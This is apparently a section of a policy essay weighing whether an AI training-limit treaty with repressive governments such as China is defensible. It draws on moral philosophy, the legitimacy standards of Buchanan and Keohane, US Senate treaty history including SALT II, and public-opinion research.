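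In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, Pogge calls the resource privilege, which lets rulers sell their country's resources, "much more than mere acquiescence". A company that buys oil from a dictator becomes the oil's legal owner worldwide, so the dictator can sell what he has seized. Finnin's *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis* explains Pogge's view that the privileges to sell resources and to borrow can encourage tyranny and corruption and deepen poverty in poor countries.

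In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse disputes Pogge's wider claim that the global order harms the poor. Risse credits that order with much of the improvement in human well-being over the past 200 years. Both could be partly right, since a system that benefits most people may still keep some tyrants in power.

An agreement to limit AI training would add little to the standing of China's leaders, who already sign treaties, borrow abroad and hold a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It could do much more for a general who has just seized power in a small country with large data centres. The other parties would need his cooperation, and might offer him recognition, money or chips to get it. That would reward his coup and give others a reason to attempt one. Leaving him out would also be dangerous, because someone could train a forbidden model in his country.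 Negotiators could reduce the harm by paying for inspections directly and offering him nothing he could use against his opponents.

### Protecting the repressed from a catastrophe

Even a government that assists repression might be right to sign. Slim reports that Lepora and Goodin think contributing to a wrong can be the best option in a bad situation. Slim's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. *Political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) uses "dirty" for compromises that people ought to make despite the wrong they involve.

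The best reason to sign an AI agreement that is silent on domestic use is that an AI catastrophe would also kill the people whom the agreement does not protect from their own governments. Suppose the agreement's training limit reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but the agreement also raises a dissident's chance of lifelong repression by 1 percentage point. If the harm to her is D from death and R from lifelong repression, the agreement reduces her expected harm by 0.05D and increases it by 0.01R. It therefore leaves her worse off only if R is more than five times D.

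If the limit reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the agreement would leave her worse off whenever lifelong repression was more than a tenth as bad as death. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much the limit would help, and experts disagree widely about both. It also fails if the other side would have accepted and complied with a version that protected her better.

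Margalit's position on such cases is unclear. In his 2005 lectures, he allowed a rotten compromise if and only if it prevented much worse cruelty and humiliation. His publisher quotes a stricter rule from the later book, that rotten compromises are not allowed "even for the sake of peace". Neither rule was written with human extinction in mind, and a disaster could kill everyone without humiliating anyone. When asked in 2009 about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said a deal might be acceptable if the weapons amounted to coercion. A rival close to building an uncontrollable AI could put other states under similar pressure.

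Margalit also objects to sacrificing one generation for the next. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808, and he thinks twenty years was about the longest delay he could accept, even if it had led to abolition. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call this one-generation limit arbitrary, according to Starr, and generally favour any compromise that improves on the status quo. Starr agrees that the limit is arbitrary, but values a rule that makes leaders afraid to sign away other people's freedom.

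A training limit would start protecting repressed people as soon as it took effect, so it would not sacrifice them to benefit later generations. But the limit might be meant to last for decades, and if it also gave their rulers new means of control, it would fail Margalit's test.

### Whether a narrow agreement would have the right to make rules

Signing an agreement may be morally permissible even if the agreement has only a weak claim to everyone else's obedience. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask what gives an international body the right to make rules. They argue that a body can have this right without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make progress towards it.

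Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard of minimal moral acceptability, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all by violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. Most institutions must respect these rights but need not promote them. They warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it could do a job nobody else is doing. Inspectors who check chips might be well placed to notice unlawful surveillance, but that does not give them a duty to stop it. Version 2 would therefore meet the standard unless its own procedures, such as tracking researchers, led to abuse.

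An institution must also provide benefits that people could not get otherwise, which Buchanan and Keohane call comparative benefit. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Version 4, with its separate agreement on rights, might be such an alternative. Version 2's silence would count against it if the two governments could have agreed on version 4 with little extra difficulty, but not if insisting on version 4 would have ended the talks.

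Integrity, their remaining substantive standard, concerns whether an institution does what it claims to do. They cite the UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, in which more than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. Version 1 would have a serious problem with integrity because it would claim to prevent dangerous AI while letting security agencies build it.

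An agreement's legitimacy also depends on which states join it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that governments which systematically violate human rights cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it, because they lack legitimacy themselves. They presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. On this view, China's signature would make a training limit effective but would give it no moral authority. The two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would also need the consent of democracies such as India, Japan and Germany to claim a right to regulate their data centres.

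Outsiders must be able to find out how the institution works and challenge its aims. An inspectorate that reported only to the US and Chinese governments would resemble the World Bank, which Buchanan and Keohane describe as answering mainly to its largest donors. The inspectorate could keep data centre details secret and still publish its decisions, its reasons and any complaints of abuse.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that fails one or two of their standards might still be legitimate if the alternative is grim, nothing better is feasible and the institution is able and willing to correct its faults. A silent agreement would have a better claim to this exception if it included a date for reviewing its scope.

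### Senate votes and SALT II

The practical argument depends on a separate question, which is whether people believe an agreement is legitimate. In the United States a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate approved the test-ban treaty of 1963 by 80 votes to 19, the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. All three were silent on Soviet repression. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26. Presidents tend to submit treaties they expect to pass, so these votes make silence look somewhat safer than it is.

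Soviet repression at home is a poor explanation for why SALT II never reached a Senate vote. Soviet courts convicted the dissidents Yuri Orlov and Anatoly Shcharansky in 1978, and President Carter signed the treaty the following year. In the 1979 Senate hearings, critics concentrated on whether its terms favoured Moscow and whether the United States could still check compliance without its listening posts in Iran, which it had lost after the revolution there. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba then delayed the debate.

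The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed SALT II in November by only 9 votes to 6. In December, days before the invasion of Afghanistan, the Armed Services Committee adopted a report critical of the treaty by 10 votes to none, with seven members abstaining. The treaty may therefore have lacked the necessary two-thirds majority even before the invasion made a vote hopeless.

Soviet repression probably added to the distrust. Senator Henry Jackson, who had tied trade to emigration, called SALT II appeasement and compared it to British policy in the 1930s. Carter reportedly refused an umbrella when he arrived in rainy Vienna to sign the treaty, to avoid looking like Chamberlain. Although the treaty was never ratified, both governments broadly observed its limits until 1986.

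The nuclear deal with Iran also did not address repression. In 2015 its opponents won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the number they needed to force a vote on rejecting it. When Trump withdrew from it three years later, he complained mainly about its expiry dates, Iran's missiles and Iran's conduct in the region.

### What voters say about abusive partners

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a foreign government's human rights record from everything else that makes it unpopular. In *Human Rights and Public Support for War* (2020), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in the United States and Britain whether to attack a hypothetical country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly told respondents either that the country respected human rights or that it did not. People were more willing to attack the abusive country, partly because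 they found it more threatening and had fewer moral objections to attacking it.

This does not show whether people would reject an agreement with such a country. Someone who finds a government threatening may want to limit its AI even more, but may also doubt that it will comply.

Research on foreign aid is more directly relevant. In *How Do People Evaluate Foreign Aid to 'Nasty' Regimes?* (2020), Tobias Heinrich and Yoshiharu Kobayashi found that people strongly disliked giving aid to governments that abused rights or rigged elections, but also valued what their own country got in return. Their dislike largely disappeared if their government engaged more with the abusive one. Voters might therefore accept a training limit more readily if it came with talks about rights, which is an argument for version 4.

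People may object less to a training limit than to aid, because aid gives a government something while a limit takes something away. A researcher could test this by describing version 2 to some voters and version 3 or 4 to others, then comparing their support. Americans may also care more about their own government's conduct than about China's. In 2026, criticism over the surveillance of Americans led OpenAI to tighten its contract with the Department of War.

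### What rights organisations have asked for

No government has yet proposed a treaty like version 2, so rights organisations have had little to react to. The closest proposal to a training limit came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter neglected the harm existing systems were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power.

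Before the Bletchley summit later that year, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the meeting a missed opportunity because it concentrated on speculative dangers from frontier AI and left out the workers and communities that AI affected most. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak kept both the agenda and the invitation.

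Most of these critics wanted a wider agenda and a place in the discussion, as campaigners had in the talks on the European convention. Their objections did not stop the summit, but a treaty that needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate is easier to block than a summit.

People living under AI surveillance can rarely say publicly what they think of such a treaty. Uyghur organisations abroad have campaigned for governments to punish the companies that supply surveillance equipment to police in Xinjiang. A training limit could be consistent with that demand without mentioning surveillance, as long as neither government rewarded the other with chips its police could use.
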